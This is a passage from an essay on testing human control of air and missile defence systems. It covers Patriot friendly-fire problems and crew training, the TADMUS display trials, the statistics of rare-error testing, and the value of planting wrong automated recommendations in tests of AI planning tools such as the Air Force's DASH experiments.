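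Training for the test ran from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. According to Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, the unit completed its training events but individuals and crews did not reach their performance targets. He reports that friendly-fire engagements during the test were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. He gives no counts, so a reader can't calculate an error rate or compare it with 2003.

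Poor training also kept the test from showing whether the design worked. It is reasonable to suspect the display or the procedure when a well-trained crew shoots at a friend, but when a badly trained crew does so, nobody can tell whether the new command post failed or its staff had never learned to use it. In TADMUS, good performance was similarly hard to explain, because the best teams had both the new display and the extra training.

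Hawley blames this partly on how the Army classified the problem. Testers treated the soldiers' performance as a matter of support, separate from the performance of the system, and wanted to assess it mostly with questionnaires. But operators new to a system often don't know what they are missing. Hawley was not a neutral observer, since he had been pressing for reforms, but the Army Evaluation Center also concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software still mostly ignored the human problems.

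*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as firing decisions that come from conscious problem solving rather than from going along with the machine. A test of this has to include wrong recommendations, because a crew that always accepts correct ones could be doing either. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

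Software that recommends plans needs the same kind of test. In 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH, a series of experiments in which battle-management crews solved planning problems with and without AI tools. The Air Force reported that the tools produced options in seconds, much faster than people working alone. Speed is useful, but measuring it does little to show whether a crew would catch a bad option, and a longer list of options takes longer to check. It would help to plant a plausible but wrong recommendation and count how many crews adopt it. Claims for new military software have often gone further than the testing supported. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010) made this complaint about digital planning systems for land warfare in *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions*.

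### What a clean record can show

A crew that completes 300 trials without a wrongful engagement could still have a true error rate of about 1%, by the same calculation as in the earlier test of engagement modes. When no errors occur, the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

A 1% error rate is far too high for air defence. If each of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 war had given the crews one opportunity for error, that rate would have produced about 410 wrongful engagements instead of two. To show with the same confidence that a new console's error rate was below two in 41,000, testers would need roughly 61,000 trials without an error. At five minutes each, those trials would take more than 5,000 hours in the simulator.

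Rare errors make it hard to compare two displays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, an experimenter needs around 4,700 trials with each display. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes only about 200 with each. Testers can get error rates that high by choosing hard cases, such as a friendly jet with a broken transponder on a missile-like path.

Testers then have to convert the results into rates for real operations. To use invented figures, if one flight in 2,000 produced a case like that, and crews fired in 10% of those cases, they would attack one flight in 20,000. A simulator can measure the 10%, but the one in 2,000 has to come from records of real operations, including near misses.

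Including hard cases in a test also changes how people behave. The students in Wilson's study shot a much smaller share of friends when most of the people they met were friends, so a test full of friendly aircraft may make a crew look more careful than it would be in a mass attack. Drills in which every alarm is a real missile probably have the opposite effect. A fair test would present the same doubtful track once among mostly friendly tracks and once among mostly hostile ones.

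*Machine Failing* cites the historian Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile-defence systems need vastly different software settings for field tests and real use. A good test result would then apply only to the settings the testers used.

### When operators get to try the design

A test may find a serious fault too late to fix it. *Machine Failing* extends its criticism of Patriot's development to military software in general, arguing that operators usually give feedback only near the end, when the basic concept is fixed. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps, according to which 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage.

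One of its examples is a Patriot battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The missile killed 28 US soldiers. The battery's computer lost tracking precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. The specialists might have changed their minds if they had asked a few crews how they used the system.

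When Hawley's team reviewed 20 years of Patriot test reports, they found early signs of the problems that appeared in 2003. Reviewers at the time had usually treated these as isolated training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

In TADMUS, earlier testing let the designers revise the display cheaply, because it ran on a personal computer and no ship depended on it. The officers who tried the prototype asked for a link between the new panels and the map, and for a way to overrule the software's priorities and threat assessments. They disliked one panel, which compared each track with typical threats. The designers dropped that panel and built the map into the next version.

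Early trials can't replace late ones, though, because a prototype on a desk will not reveal that two radars interfere with each other or that a satellite link drops half its messages, as the Tomahawk's once did. Each change to the software may also invalidate earlier test results, so a programme that lets operators reshape the design has to pay for testing the finished version again, with crews who have had time to learn it.
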